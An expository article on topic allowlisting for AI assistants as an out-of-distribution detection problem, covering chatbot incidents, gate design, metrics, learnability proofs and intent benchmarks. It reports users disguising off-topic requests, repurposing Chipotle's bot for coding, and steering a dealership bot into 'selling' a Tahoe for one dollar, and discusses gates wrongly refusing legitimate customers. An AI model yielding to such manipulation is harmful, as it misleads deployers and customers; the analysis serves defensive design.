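# Topic allowlisting for AI assistants as an out-of-distribution detection problem

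## What it means to restrict an assistant to permitted topics

Topic restriction means making an AI assistant answer requests on certain subjects and decline all others. For instance, a telephone company that uses a language model for billing questions wants it to explain charges and take payments, but not to write software or advise on a divorce. The assistant's scope is the set of requests that the deployer (the company running the assistant) wants answered. The deployer can define the scope with a written rule, examples, or both. Requests outside the scope are off-topic, and most of them are harmless. Restriction takes effort because the underlying models are general-purpose. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2026) points out that even models that avoid harmful content often answer any question, relevant or not.

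Enforcing a scope is a detection problem, because some component has to decide whether each new request falls within it. Machine-learning researchers have older names for problems like this. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than a reference set, which here is the permitted requests. Open-set recognition means classifying inputs when some may belong to classes that the system never saw in training and must reject.

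The best-known recent failure involves the restaurant chain Chipotle, though part of the story is disputed. In March 2026, a screenshot circulated on social media that appeared to show Pepper, the chain's ordering and support bot, writing code for a customer. Chipotle's communications manager told CIO magazine that someone had Photoshopped the post and that Pepper did not use generative AI and could not code (*AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot*, 2026). She did not answer follow-up questions about what Pepper runs on, and the apparent original poster did not reply to the magazine.

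The denial looked weaker two months later, in June, when Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reported as fact that developers had found that Pepper would write Python. One of them, Maksim Soltan, worked out the protocol behind the chat window. Another, Rob Dezendorf, then connected Pepper to OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, and released the result as ChipotlAI Max. Downes (2026), in *ChipotlAI-Max*, quotes the project's page as saying that Pepper solves programming-interview problems and runs on Amelia, a conversation system from IPsoft. Chipotle soon changed its product to block the project.

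The project and the company's reaction to it are established, but the authenticity of the March screenshot remains unconfirmed. The broader claim that Pepper could not code is hard to reconcile with a coding tool built on top of it. Still, Gizmodo's article describes no test by its own reporter, and a company would have reason to close an exposed interface regardless of what it produced. The evidence on Amazon is firmer because CIO's staff reproduced the misuse of its customer service bot. Circulating examples showed that bot producing the Fibonacci sequence and a complete recipe for spaghetti bolognese.

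In December 2023, users of a chatbot at a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, posted screenshots in which it wrote Python for the equations of fluid flow and appeared to recommend Ford. The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer's AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1* could not confirm them first-hand because, about a day later, the same vendor's chatbots were refusing every question unrelated to cars, even when the question included a vague attempt to connect it to cars. The most famous exchange was about buying a car. According to the AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville*, a user steered the bot into agreeing with any statement, and it then "sold" him a 2024 Tahoe for one dollar and called the offer legally binding. Even a perfect topic restriction might well have allowed that conversation, since the price of a Tahoe is within a Chevrolet dealer's scope.

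### What a failed restriction costs

Computing is the most obvious loss. Providers commonly charge for language models by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. Nik Kale of the Coalition for Secure AI told CIO that an ordinary question about an order takes 200 to 300 tokens, while a request to reverse a linked list (a standard programming exercise) takes more than 2,000. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, estimated that if 5 to 8% of traffic is off-purpose or highly complex, it can account for a quarter or more of the spending. The estimate is plausible, because if one session in twenty costs ten times as much as the others, those sessions make up about a third of the bill.

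The inputs, however, are guesses by people in the industry, and others in the industry doubt them. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group asked why anyone would bother freeloading when free chatbots exist, and Nader Henein of Gartner noted that most large organisations pay a flat rate or run their own models. A follow-up column, *This problem might not need a solution* (2026), suggests that ignoring the freeloaders may be the best response. A law professor whom Gizmodo interviewed thought Chipotle's costs were not meaningfully affected. On this evidence, computing costs alone seem a weak reason for most deployers to build anything elaborate.

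Liability is a better reason. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger named Moffatt wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal disagreed because, as McMillan's *A Word of Caution* summarises the ruling, the chatbot is part of the airline's website and the airline is responsible for everything on it. The damages were small, at $650.88 according to Dentons' *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*. Bereavement fares were a permitted topic, so no topic restriction would have prevented the error. But a deployer is presumably just as responsible when its billing assistant answers questions about tax law, a subject on which the deployer has checked nothing.

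Legislators have started to address that situation. A New York bill, S7263, would bar the "proprietor" of a chatbot from giving substantive advice that the law reserves for licensed professionals and lawyers. Yolin (2026) explains in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* that the term covers a company that only deploys the chatbot, but not the developer that licenses the technology to it. Injured users could sue, and under the New York State Senate's text, notifying them that they are talking to a machine would not free the proprietor from liability. In April 2026, the law firm Dechert called the bill's future uncertain and pointed to a similar Virginia bill that never got past committee.

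Harm to reputation is harder to quantify. The Watsonville dealer took its chatbot down, and General Motors contacted The Autopian unprompted to stress that individual dealers had chosen the tool. St-Maurice worried that someone who gets free code out of a support bot will wonder what else they can get from it.

Deployers also can't rely on the courts to enforce topic restrictions. Joseph DeMarco, a cybercrime lawyer, compared using Chipotle's chatbot, Pepper, for code to taking too many free samples at a supermarket, and didn't consider it hacking. Chipotle might win a claim under its terms of use, but damages would be hard to quantify. Dezendorf's published instructions for doing the same with other companies' chatbots, including Home Depot's and Expedia's, seemed to carry more legal risk.

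### Allowlists and denylists

A deployer can restrict an assistant with either a denylist of topics it must refuse, with all others permitted, or an allowlist of topics it may answer, with all others refused.

Filters against harmful content mostly work as denylists, which is reasonable because harmful requests are a small part of what people ask. Yunis and colleagues observe that topic restriction reverses the proportions, since the set to reject is far larger than the set to accept. A restaurant that puts programming on its assistant's denylist will later need to add recipes, then homework, and it will learn of each gap from the users who find it.

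The principle of least privilege is a standard defence in computer security against threats that nobody can list in advance. It gives each user or program only the access it needs for its task. Hernandez applies this principle to AI in *On Passive-Scoping as a method for Large Language Model Robustness to Jailbreaks*, an MIT thesis of May 2025. Hernandez argues that developers cannot anticipate every attack or unwanted capability, so they should specify the knowledge and capabilities a system ought to keep and restrict all others by default, an approach the thesis calls passive scoping. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues make much the same case in a post on the forum LessWrong. They compare case-by-case blocking to a game of whack-a-mole and propose that an organisation's purpose should set the limits of its AI services. Hernandez co-wrote the post, so the two texts are closer to one argument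 than to two independent ones.

The argument has force, but the analogy with computer security is incomplete. A file server can check whether a user's name is on a list, but a person or model has to classify a sentence in ordinary English as "billing" or not, and the classification can be wrong. Under default refusal, the assistant therefore also turns away every legitimate request that the deployer failed to foresee. For example, a customer might write that her father has died and ask what happens to his account. If nobody included such a request in the examples, an allowlist that follows them closely will turn her away. *AI token freeloaders* likewise argues that limiting customers to business-related questions is hard to do without blocking real customers.

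Whether a topic restriction is worthwhile depends on the deployment. If a burrito restaurant's assistant answers an off-topic request for a recipe, it costs the restaurant a few cents, while refusing a customer may lose it an order. For a pharmacy's assistant, answering an off-topic question could easily do more harm than refusing a legitimate one.

### Where the gate can sit

A gate is any component that decides whether a request is in scope. It can work before, inside or after the assistant's model. Suppose a user of the telephone company's billing assistant types, "For my billing records, write a Python script that reverses a list of charges." This is a disguised request, an off-topic request that the user has reworded to look permitted without changing the content it asks for.

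A gate placed before the model receives only the text of the request. It might be a small classifier, or a program that compares the text with stored examples of billing questions. If the user had asked only for a script that reverses a list, such a gate would probably have stopped the request, and the deployer would have paid almost nothing because the large model would not have run. The disguised version contains "billing", "records" and "charges", so it may pass.

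If a request reaches the model, the model reads it after the system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions. These might tell the model to answer questions about billing and decline anything else. This restriction is the easiest to set up, since it takes a few sentences of English and no extra software, but it is weak. Kale called it "the AI equivalent of a velvet rope", and Yunis and colleagues found system prompts insufficient on all three of the mid-sized models they compared. Delcourt and colleagues got a similar result on two small models. A deployer can also train the model to refuse off-topic requests, or attach a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity while it processes the request. Training may make the model worse at the permitted work, so Yunis and colleagues count good answers to permitted requests as part of the task, alongside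 refusals.

If the model complies with a disguised off-topic request, a gate placed after the model can still inspect the reply. A block of Python looks nothing like an answer about a phone bill, however the user phrased the question, so the disguise is mostly ineffective at this stage. But the deployer has already paid for the tokens, and customers with legitimate questions have to wait while the gate checks their answers.

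Deployers can combine these positions, but external gates don't change what the model can produce once a request gets past them. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) argues that filters and ordinary safety training share this limit, because the capability stays in the model's weights and some prompt may still reach it. The paper proposes a model with an adjustable internal setting that limits how much of its computation is available for each request. Hernandez's passive scoping also aims to limit the model itself. The thesis reports that filters on the model's internal features increased safety more than prompting or a common form of fine-tuning did, but left room for improvement.

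### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Most gates do not produce a yes or a no directly. They produce a number, and the deployer decides where to cut.

A common way to compute an off-topic score uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, built so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The deployer computes embeddings for a collection of permitted requests in advance. When a new request arrives, the gate computes its embedding and measures the distance to the nearest permitted example. That distance can serve as the score, since a request that is farther away is less similar to anything on the allowlist. A classifier can also provide a score by estimating the probability that a request is off-topic. The threshold is the score at which the gate starts to refuse.

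The following ten requests to the billing assistant, with invented scores, are enough to show how this works.

| Request | In scope? | Off-topic score |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you charge me twice in March? | yes | 0.05 |
| I want to change the card on my account | yes | 0.10 |
| When is my next payment due? | yes | 0.15 |
| Is this late fee legal in my state? | no | 0.30 |
| Can I get my invoice in Spanish? | yes | 0.35 |
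| Can I deduct this bill from my taxes? | no | 0.45 |
| Which of your competitors is cheapest? | no | 0.55 |
| My father died. What happens to his account? | yes | 0.60 |
| Give me a recipe for spaghetti bolognese | no | 0.90 |
| Reverse a linked list in Python | no | 0.95 |

With a threshold of 0.50, the gate refuses every request that scores 0.50 or more. This produces one wrongful refusal, of the woman whose father died, and two wrongful acceptances, of the questions about the late fee and the tax deduction. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 stops all five off-topic requests but also refuses the customer who wants an invoice in Spanish. Raising it to 0.70 gets every billing customer an answer but also lets through three off-topic requests. No threshold gets all ten requests right, because the scores of on-topic and off-topic requests overlap.

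Researchers usually compare gates by AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", because it does not depend on one choice of threshold. The curve plots the share of off-topic requests caught against the share of permitted requests refused as the threshold moves across the whole scale. The area under it is the chance that a random off-topic request gets a higher off-topic score than a random permitted one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The example has five requests of each kind, which make 25 pairs of one off-topic and one permitted request. The off-topic request has the higher score in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84.

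A deployer still has to pick a threshold, and even with a respectable AUROC, that can mean choosing between refusing many permitted requests and letting in many off-topic ones. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% detection, is the share of permitted requests refused when the threshold is set to catch 95% of off-topic ones. Lower is better. With only five off-topic requests, catching 95% means catching all five, so the threshold must drop to 0.30. Two of the five permitted requests are then refused, and the FPR95 is 40%. Some papers instead set the threshold to accept 95% of permitted requests and report the share of off-topic ones that get in. On the same ten scores that gives 60%, so a reader has to check which definition a paper uses before comparing its figures with those from other papers. Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how rare off-topic requests are in real traffic, although that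 rarity greatly affects what share of a gate's refusals are mistakes.

Both figures depend on which off-topic requests the tester picked. The recipe and linked-list requests are far off-topic, meaning they differ from billing questions in subject and style. The other three are near off-topic, meaning they share the style or field of permitted requests and differ only in what they ask. The AUROC would be 1 if the test contained only the two far requests, and 11/15 (about 0.73) if it contained only the three near ones. The off-topic request this gate is most likely to let through is a question about the law, which has the lowest score of the five.

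## Permitted topics as an open-set recognition problem

The question about the late fee scored below the threshold because it resembles a billing question, and the score measured only resemblance. A formal statement of the problem distinguishes this resemblance from whether the deployer wants the assistant to answer the question.

Yunis and colleagues write topic restriction as a function. Let Q be the set of all possible requests, and let the scope S be a subset of Q. Let R be the set of possible replies, and let ⊥ be a symbol for refusal that does not belong to R. A restricted assistant is a function f that takes a request q from Q and returns either a reply or ⊥:

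f(q) ∈ R if q ∈ S, and f(q) = ⊥ if q ∉ S.

The definition puts every request either inside S or outside it, a stricter division than most conversations allow, and doesn't allow the assistant to ask a customer what she meant. It also treats each request separately, so a message like "And the month before?" has no clear status unless q stands for the whole conversation so far. Above all, the definition takes S as given and doesn't specify how a machine would recognise its members.

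A gate refuses request x whenever its off-topic score s(x) reaches the threshold t. A perfect gate would refuse exactly the requests outside S. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) sets the same task for AI agents that each serve one domain. Given a request and an agent's scope, the task is to decide whether the agent should handle the request or the system should reject or reroute it. The paper treats this as OOD detection, with the permitted requests following a distribution induced by the scope. This adds an assumption, because a scope is only a set of requests, while a distribution also specifies how often each one occurs.

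### Why an ordinary classifier accepts everything

Suppose the telephone company already has a classifier that routes messages to three desks: charges, payments and account details. For each message, the classifier computes one number per desk, called a logit. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that sum to 1 whatever the message is. For "Reverse a linked list in Python" the logits might be 0.2, 0.1 and 2.5, which become 8%, 8% and 84%, so the request goes to account details. The 84% only shows that account details fits better than the other two desks, and doesn't measure whether the request fits any of them.

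A classifier of this kind assumes a closed set, in which every input belongs to one of the training classes. In *Toward Open Set Recognition*, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) observed that almost all earlier recognition experiments in computer vision had tested under the same assumption. Open-set recognition drops it. According to the paper, the danger lies in open space, the part of the input space far from any training example. A linear classifier divides the space with a flat boundary and labels everything on each side, however far away, so it assigns labels in regions where no training data supports them.

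Open-space risk measures how much of this a classifier does:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_B f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier accepts x as a member of the class and 0 elsewhere. O is the open space, and B is a ball large enough to hold both O and the training examples of the class. The risk is therefore the share of the accepted volume that lies far from every example.

Suppose, in one dimension, that all the permitted examples fall between 0 and 1 and that B runs from −10 to 10. A gate that accepts everything above 0 accepts a stretch of length 10, of which 9 is open space, so its risk is 0.9. A gate that accepts only 0 to 1.5 has a risk of 0.5/1.5, or one third. A gate that accepts only 0 to 1 has zero risk but refuses a customer's request that lands at 1.2. For this reason, open-set recognition minimises the sum R_O(f) + λR_E(f), where R_E is the error on the training data and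 λ sets its weight.

For a topic gate, open-space risk is more useful as a concept than as a measurement, because volume depends on how the embedding arranges texts, and a huge region that no user writes into counts for more than a small one that receives half the traffic. A gate with zero open-space risk could also still answer the late-fee question, which sits close to permitted examples and so isn't in open space.

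### Changes of meaning and changes of style

A request can differ from the permitted examples in topic or in style. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the standard terms semantic shift, for the appearance of classes absent from training, and covariate shift, for a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between input and correct label the same. A topic gate should respond only to semantic shift. If billing is a permitted topic, the gate should accept a billing question even when the customer types in capitals or takes four paragraphs to reach the point.

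*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) makes this precise for text, using the name "background shift" for a change of style or domain. The paper assumes that the features of a text x split into two independent parts, meaning features m, which depend on the label y, and background features b, which do not. A classifier estimates the probability of a label given the text, and Bayes' rule gives

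p(y | x) ∝ p(m | y) p(b) p(y).

The factor p(b) is the same for every label, so it cancels when the classifier compares labels. A density model instead estimates the probability of the text, p(x) = p(m) p(b), so an unusual background lowers the estimate just as an unusual meaning does.

The experiments mostly support this. The researchers fine-tuned two language models as detectors. RoBERTa, trained as a classifier, scored each text by the probability of its most probable label. GPT-2, the density model, was trained on the permitted texts and scored each new text by how predictable its words were. To test changes of meaning, the researchers treated the five most frequent categories of HuffPost news as permitted and the other 36 as unknown. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.79 and the density model 0.60. On encyclopedia entries, with four permitted classes and ten unknown, the figures were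 0.89 and 0.75. For changes of background, the density model did better on 11 of 12 pairs of datasets. When the permitted and unknown texts came from two collections of film reviews that differed in review length, it reached 0.98 and the classifier 0.66.

That 0.98 is a success in the paper, but it would be a serious failure for a topic gate. Both collections contain film reviews, so an assistant restricted to films should accept both. A gate that separated them this well would refuse customers because of the length of their messages.

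This result doesn't establish that topic gates should use classifier confidence. The labels in the film experiment were "positive" and "negative", so anything that didn't bear on sentiment counted as background, including the subject of the review. When the same researchers tested Yelp reviews of local businesses, the classifier trained on short film reviews could barely tell the two apart, with an AUROC of 0.58. As the theory predicts, it ignored the background, which here included the topic. Whether a feature counts as meaning or background therefore depends on the decision the labels encode. A classifier is likely to attend to topic only if its labels are topics, and even then the deployer has to decide which differences count as background. A company that serves customers in Spanish and English can treat language as a matter of style, but a company that has lawyers check only its English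 answers needs to treat language as part of the scope.

### Where the analogy breaks down

OOD detection normally flags inputs that a model wasn't trained to handle, such as a picture of an aeroplane given to an image classifier trained only on cats and dogs. The telephone company's assistant, however, can handle questions about linked lists. Its developers trained the underlying model on text about nearly every subject, and it may well write Python better than it explains roaming charges. Shaheen and Mendelson note that training on such broad data has blurred the boundary between what is in distribution and what is not. For a topic gate, "out of distribution" therefore has to mean outside the deployer's scope, regardless of the model's training data. The model's confidence in its answer is then a poor signal, since it can be high even when the answer is completely off-topic. But broad training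 also helps, because the model has presumably learned to tell programming from billing, a distinction that training a classifier only on billing messages wouldn't require.

A second difference is that many deployers define a scope without any data. The formal theory starts from a sample of permitted inputs, and Yunis and colleagues by default trained their models on 2,048 prompts to accept and 2,048 to reject. A company launching an assistant may have only one sentence, such as "Answer questions about billing and decline anything else." Someone can write examples to match the rule, but it also covers requests they don't think of, such as the one from the woman whose father has died. A rule can also have exceptions that no set of permitted examples shows. For instance, a thousand permitted questions about late fees don't show that the deployer wants the assistant to decline questions about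 whether late fees are lawful.

Users add a further complication because they can rephrase a request and try again after a chatbot refuses it, whereas the standard definitions fix the source of off-topic inputs before anyone builds the detector.

### Whether anyone can learn a scope from examples

Proofs show that the task is impossible in general, even without users who push back. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when an algorithm can learn to detect unknown inputs from permitted examples alone. They considered families of situations, where each situation is a source of permitted inputs mixed with a source of unknown ones. They call detection learnable for a family if, as the examples accumulate, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error that its class of models allows, at a rate that holds for every situation in the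 family.

Let α be the share of off-topic requests in the traffic. For a gate that only accepts or refuses, the total error is

R_α = (1 − α) × (rate of wrongful refusal) + α × (rate of wrongful acceptance).

A problem arises when the same input can be either permitted or off-topic. Some customers write "Can you check my statement?" about a phone bill, and others write it about a personal statement for a university application. Suppose this message makes up a fifth of permitted requests and a fifth of off-topic ones, and that the gate classifies everything else correctly. If α is the share of all requests that are off-topic, the gate's total error is 0.2α if it allows the message and 0.2(1 − α) if it refuses. Allowing the message therefore gives the lower error only when α is below one half, and a gate trained only on permitted examples has no data from which to estimate α.

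Fang and colleagues turn this into a test, the linear condition, which requires the lowest achievable total error to equal (1 − α) times the lowest achievable rate of wrongful refusal plus α times the lowest achievable rate of wrongful acceptance. In the example, a gate that answers everything has no wrongful refusals, and a gate that refuses everything has no wrongful acceptances, so the condition requires a total error of zero. But the lowest achievable error at α = 0.5 is 0.1, so the condition fails, and they prove that the problem is therefore not learnable.

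Detection can be unlearnable even when permitted and unknown inputs never overlap, as with a scope in the sense of Yunis and colleagues, where every request is either in S or not. Fang and colleagues prove this for certain classes of models in a second impossibility theorem. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extend the theorem to all models, refuting a conjecture from the earlier paper about when detection is learnable. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many scopes, some of which exclude points right beside the examples, and a learner that guards against all of them must refuse nearly everything. Garov and Chaudhuri also show that no learning rule can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) across all such situations. If 5% of traffic is off-topic, that bound is 4.75%, only slightly below the 5% error with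 no gate.

Dropping the fixed threshold and requiring only a good ranking of requests does not help either. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of the first paper, proves parallel impossibility results for AUROC.

These are worst cases, and both groups also prove that detection becomes learnable under extra assumptions. The most natural assumption for a topic gate is that every off-topic request lies more than some known distance τ from every permitted one. The gate can then accept any request within τ of a permitted example with no risk of a wrongful acceptance. As examples accumulate, the gate covers more of the permitted scope and wrongly refuses fewer requests. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if the permitted region also has a known maximum width, a fixed number of examples suffices for any desired accuracy. Without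 that limit, the method still works eventually, but nobody can say in advance how many examples it needs.

Detection is also learnable without a gap if the two kinds of request never coincide and the density of either kind can't change abruptly from one point to the next. Off-topic requests must then be rare close to permitted ones, or permitted requests must thin out before the off-topic region begins. Detection can still be unlearnable in two or more dimensions if the permitted region is convex, meaning that everything between two permitted points is also permitted. This is because nearly all the permitted requests may sit on the region's edge.

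Fang and colleagues identify a favourable case, in which the number of possible inputs is finite and the model is flexible enough to represent almost any division of them. Text meets the first condition because messages have a maximum length, but this helps little. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 possible messages of 20 tokens, far more than any customer service log will cover.

This should worry the telephone company very little when requests are far off topic. Recipes and linked lists plausibly lie far from billing questions in any decent embedding, and that is where detection should succeed according to the theory. For near requests, the assumptions look doubtful. "Is this late fee correct?" and "Is this late fee legal?" differ by one word, and the deployer wants to answer only one of them. Users who disguise off-topic requests are deliberately making them resemble permitted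 ones. Fang and colleagues say that near detection may not be learnable and leave its feasibility open, and the smoothness conditions that Garov and Chaudhuri add are hard to check on real traffic.

The theorems also concern detectors trained only on permitted examples. Much of the difficulty is that the same examples fit many scopes, and a written rule resolves some of that ambiguity. If the rule excludes legal questions, the gate doesn't have to infer the exclusion from their absence. These impossibility results therefore don't apply to a gate that is given the rule or trained on examples of what to refuse. That is a reason to give a gate more than permitted requests, although it may still fail, for example by misinterpreting the rule.

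When a designer can't avoid overlap, Fang and colleagues also advise dividing the permitted inputs into several labelled classes instead of treating them as one. The telephone company, for example, would sort billing requests by intent. But the advice rests on a conjecture about special cases, so it is a weak reason to do much labelling work.

### The "wrong questions" objection

Fang and colleagues ask whether detection is possible, while Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to the detectors that people build. Most of these detectors take a classifier trained on the permitted classes and examine either its internal features or its confidence. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that the features show whether the classifier represents an input in an unusual way, and the confidence shows whether it is uncertain between known labels,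 but neither is the same as whether the input comes from a different distribution from the training data.

Confidence shows the difference between the two questions most clearly. If a customer writes, "I want to change my card and dispute a charge," the three-desk classifier may give 48% to payments and 47% to charges, because both are right. It gave the linked-list request 84%. A gate that refuses requests when the top probability is low would therefore refuse the customer's request and accept the linked-list one. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs. Classifiers were unsure about pictures containing several objects, even though these came from the training distribution, and confidence separated them from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 image models, with the threshold set to accept 95% of permitted images, confidence-based scores wrongly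 accepted more than 60% of the unknown ones on average.

Features fail in a different way, because a classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart. Li and colleagues trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Because the training hadn't required it to distinguish dogs from cats, their features overlapped almost entirely, and a standard distance score reached an AUROC of 0.537, close to chance. The problem is smaller in larger models. But even when useful features exist, the detector has to give weight to the right ones. On models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, keeping only the most relevant feature dimensions raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, finding those dimensions required access to the unknown images, and the best choice for one unknown dataset made detection worse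 on others.

Li and colleagues argue that replacing the classifier with a model of the permitted inputs, and refusing whatever is improbable, also fails to measure whether an input is off-topic. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is off-topic is proportional to p(x | off-topic)/p(x), and p(x) alone does not determine that ratio. In their example, permitted inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unknown inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The accurate model of the permitted inputs gives −2 and 2 the same score, although nearly all unknown inputs lie to the right of 0. Its AUROC works out at 0.86. A wildly inaccurate model centred far to the left ranks inputs by how far right they are, and detects unknown inputs better, with an AUROC of 0.92.

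*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) shows that some apparent detection failures come from flawed benchmarks. One benchmark included a class from the training data among its supposed unknowns, so it penalised a detector for recognising that class. Correcting the flaw raised AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents this finding as complementary to that of Li and colleagues and does not dispute their diagnosis.

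The objection is also somewhat weaker for topic gates than for image classifiers. Most of the evidence comes from photographs. The one language experiment used a model trained to judge how two sentences relate. At confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of permitted examples, the model accepted more than 95% of the examples from one outside dataset, SNLI, and more than 92% from another, QNLI. SNLI poses the same task with sentences from other sources, and *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* classes the difference as mainly one of background, so a gate that should ignore style would be right to accept those examples. QNLI poses a different task, so accepting its examples is still an error.

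The cat-and-dog argument is also weaker, though it still applies, when the features come from a general-purpose language model, because training encourages such a model to distinguish almost everything people write about. Li and colleagues tested a very large image model trained on internet-scale data and found that, on a difficult set of unknown classes, even the best possible detector using its features would have an error of over 5%. A topic gate also faces the problem of choosing features, because the dimensions that separate billing from recipes may not separate billing from tax advice.

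The most natural fix, according to Li and colleagues, is to train the classifier with an extra class for "anything else". This suits a topic gate because off-topic requests are easy to collect. In their test, the permitted classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the extra class contained cups and skyscrapers. The classifier rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the permitted classes. A deployer who fills the extra class with requests about recipes and Python should expect a similar failure on the question about the late fee.

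## The test sets for off-topic detection and what they leave out

A deployer would find that failure only by testing the gate on requests like the late-fee question, and the standard test sets contain few of these. Researchers built most of the sets between 2018 and 2020 for an older kind of dialogue system, which sorts each message into one of a fixed list of intents, or labels for what the user wants, such as checking a balance. To test a topic gate, researchers treat the listed intents as the scope and everything else as off-topic.

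### How researchers built the main sets

The usual benchmark is CLINC150, which Larson, Mahendran and colleagues introduced in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019). It has 22,500 permitted requests, 150 for each of 150 intents, in ten domains that include banking, travel and cooking. Another 1,200 requests match none of the intents. "Move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking" is permitted, and "how are my sports teams doing" is off-topic. Crowd workers wrote all the requests. Some of the off-topic ones were failed attempts at a permitted intent, and others answered prompts on subjects that the researchers had found on Quora and Wikipedia. Only about 69% of the requests that workers wrote for the off-topic prompts fell outside all 150 intents, so someone who knew the whole list had to check them.

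The first results were poor. BERT, an early language model from Google, sorted 96% of the permitted requests correctly but caught only 52% of the off-topic ones when it refused requests below a confidence threshold. The detector with the highest recall caught 66% after training on 250 off-topic examples. By 2021, detectors had nearly solved the test set. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) reported a detector that reached an AUROC of 0.984 without any off-topic training data. It refused about 7% of permitted requests when it caught 95% of off-topic ones.

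ROSTD takes its permitted requests from an existing set of about 43,000 voice commands on subjects such as alarms and the weather. In *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) showed annotators examples of each of the dozen permitted intents, then had them write about 4,590 sentences outside those intents, such as "fix a pot of coffee" and "how much did I spend yesterday". Two other people judged each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. Asking people to write sentences clearly outside a list of intents probably discourages them from writing borderline ones. Podolskiy and colleagues' detector reached an AUROC of 0.998 on ROSTD.

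SNIPS has about 14,500 commands in only seven intents, including weather requests and book ratings. *Snips Voice Platform* (Coucke, Saade and colleagues, 2018) describes how the company behind it, which made voice assistants, generated the training data without collecting any from users. SNIPS has no off-topic requests, so testers remove some intents from the training data and treat those as off-topic. If they remove book ratings, for example, a request to give a novel four stars becomes off-topic. The result depends heavily on which intents they remove. Podolskiy and colleagues found the test especially hard when they permitted searches for film screenings but not for creative works.

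BANKING77 makes finer distinctions, dividing 13,083 customer-service questions about banking into 77 intents. Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020) released it in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*. "Could you assist me in finding my lost card?" belongs to one intent, and a question about using the card again after finding it belongs to another. BANKING77 has no off-topic questions either, so testers hold out some intents or borrow requests from CLINC150.

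News datasets can test topics in the same way. AGNews sorts about 127,600 items into world news, sports, business, and science and technology, so a tester can permit three classes and treat the fourth as off-topic. But news items aren't user requests. Even if a gate recognises business stories, it may not be able to tell a question about a company's share price from a request for investment advice.

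### Borrowed requests and held-out classes

Off-topic requests borrowed from another dataset are usually far from the allowed topics, while those made by holding out classes of the same dataset are close to them. *Enhancing the Generalization for Intent Classification and Out-of-Domain Detection in SLU* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) used the first design, treating questions about air travel, SNIPS commands and questions about films as off-topic for one another. Both designs are still in use, and Shaheen and Mendelson tested their method on each in 2026.

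Borrowing off-topic examples from another dataset makes detectors look better than they are, because the two datasets differ in more than topic. Requests in CLINC150 average eight words and were converted to lower case, with the final punctuation removed. Posts from an online discussion group are longer and have capitals, so a detector could tell the two apart by capital letters alone.

In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) show how large this effect can be. They used the language model RoBERTa without further training and measured how far each new text's embedding was from the embeddings of permitted texts. The permitted texts were posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions, and the off-topic texts came from seven other datasets. On six of the seven, including CLINC150, the AUROC was 1.000, and the detector accepted no off-topic texts when its threshold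 was set to accept 95% of permitted ones. On the seventh, a set of film reviews, the AUROC was 0.99.

The embeddings did this while barely separating the newsgroups' own topics. The average embeddings of different topics were only about 1.5 degrees apart, compared with about 91 degrees after the researchers trained the model to classify the topics. The distances probably reflected which collection a text came from more than what it was about. Before this training, the model separated two collections of film reviews with an AUROC of up to 0.996, as the density model in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* had also done.

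Uppaal and colleagues then split a single news collection, NewsCategory, into permitted and off-topic classes. The untrained model's AUROC fell to 0.82 with one distance measure and 0.55, close to guessing, with another. A threshold that accepted 95% of permitted items also accepted 85% of off-topic items with the first measure and 94% with the second. Training on the permitted classes raised the better AUROC to 0.93 and cut the share of off-topic items accepted to 47%. The same kind of training made detection worse on the borrowed datasets, so a deployer who tested only on those would have chosen the untrained model, which was the worst option on the news split. The paper reports this reversal and claims near-perfect detection only for far data.

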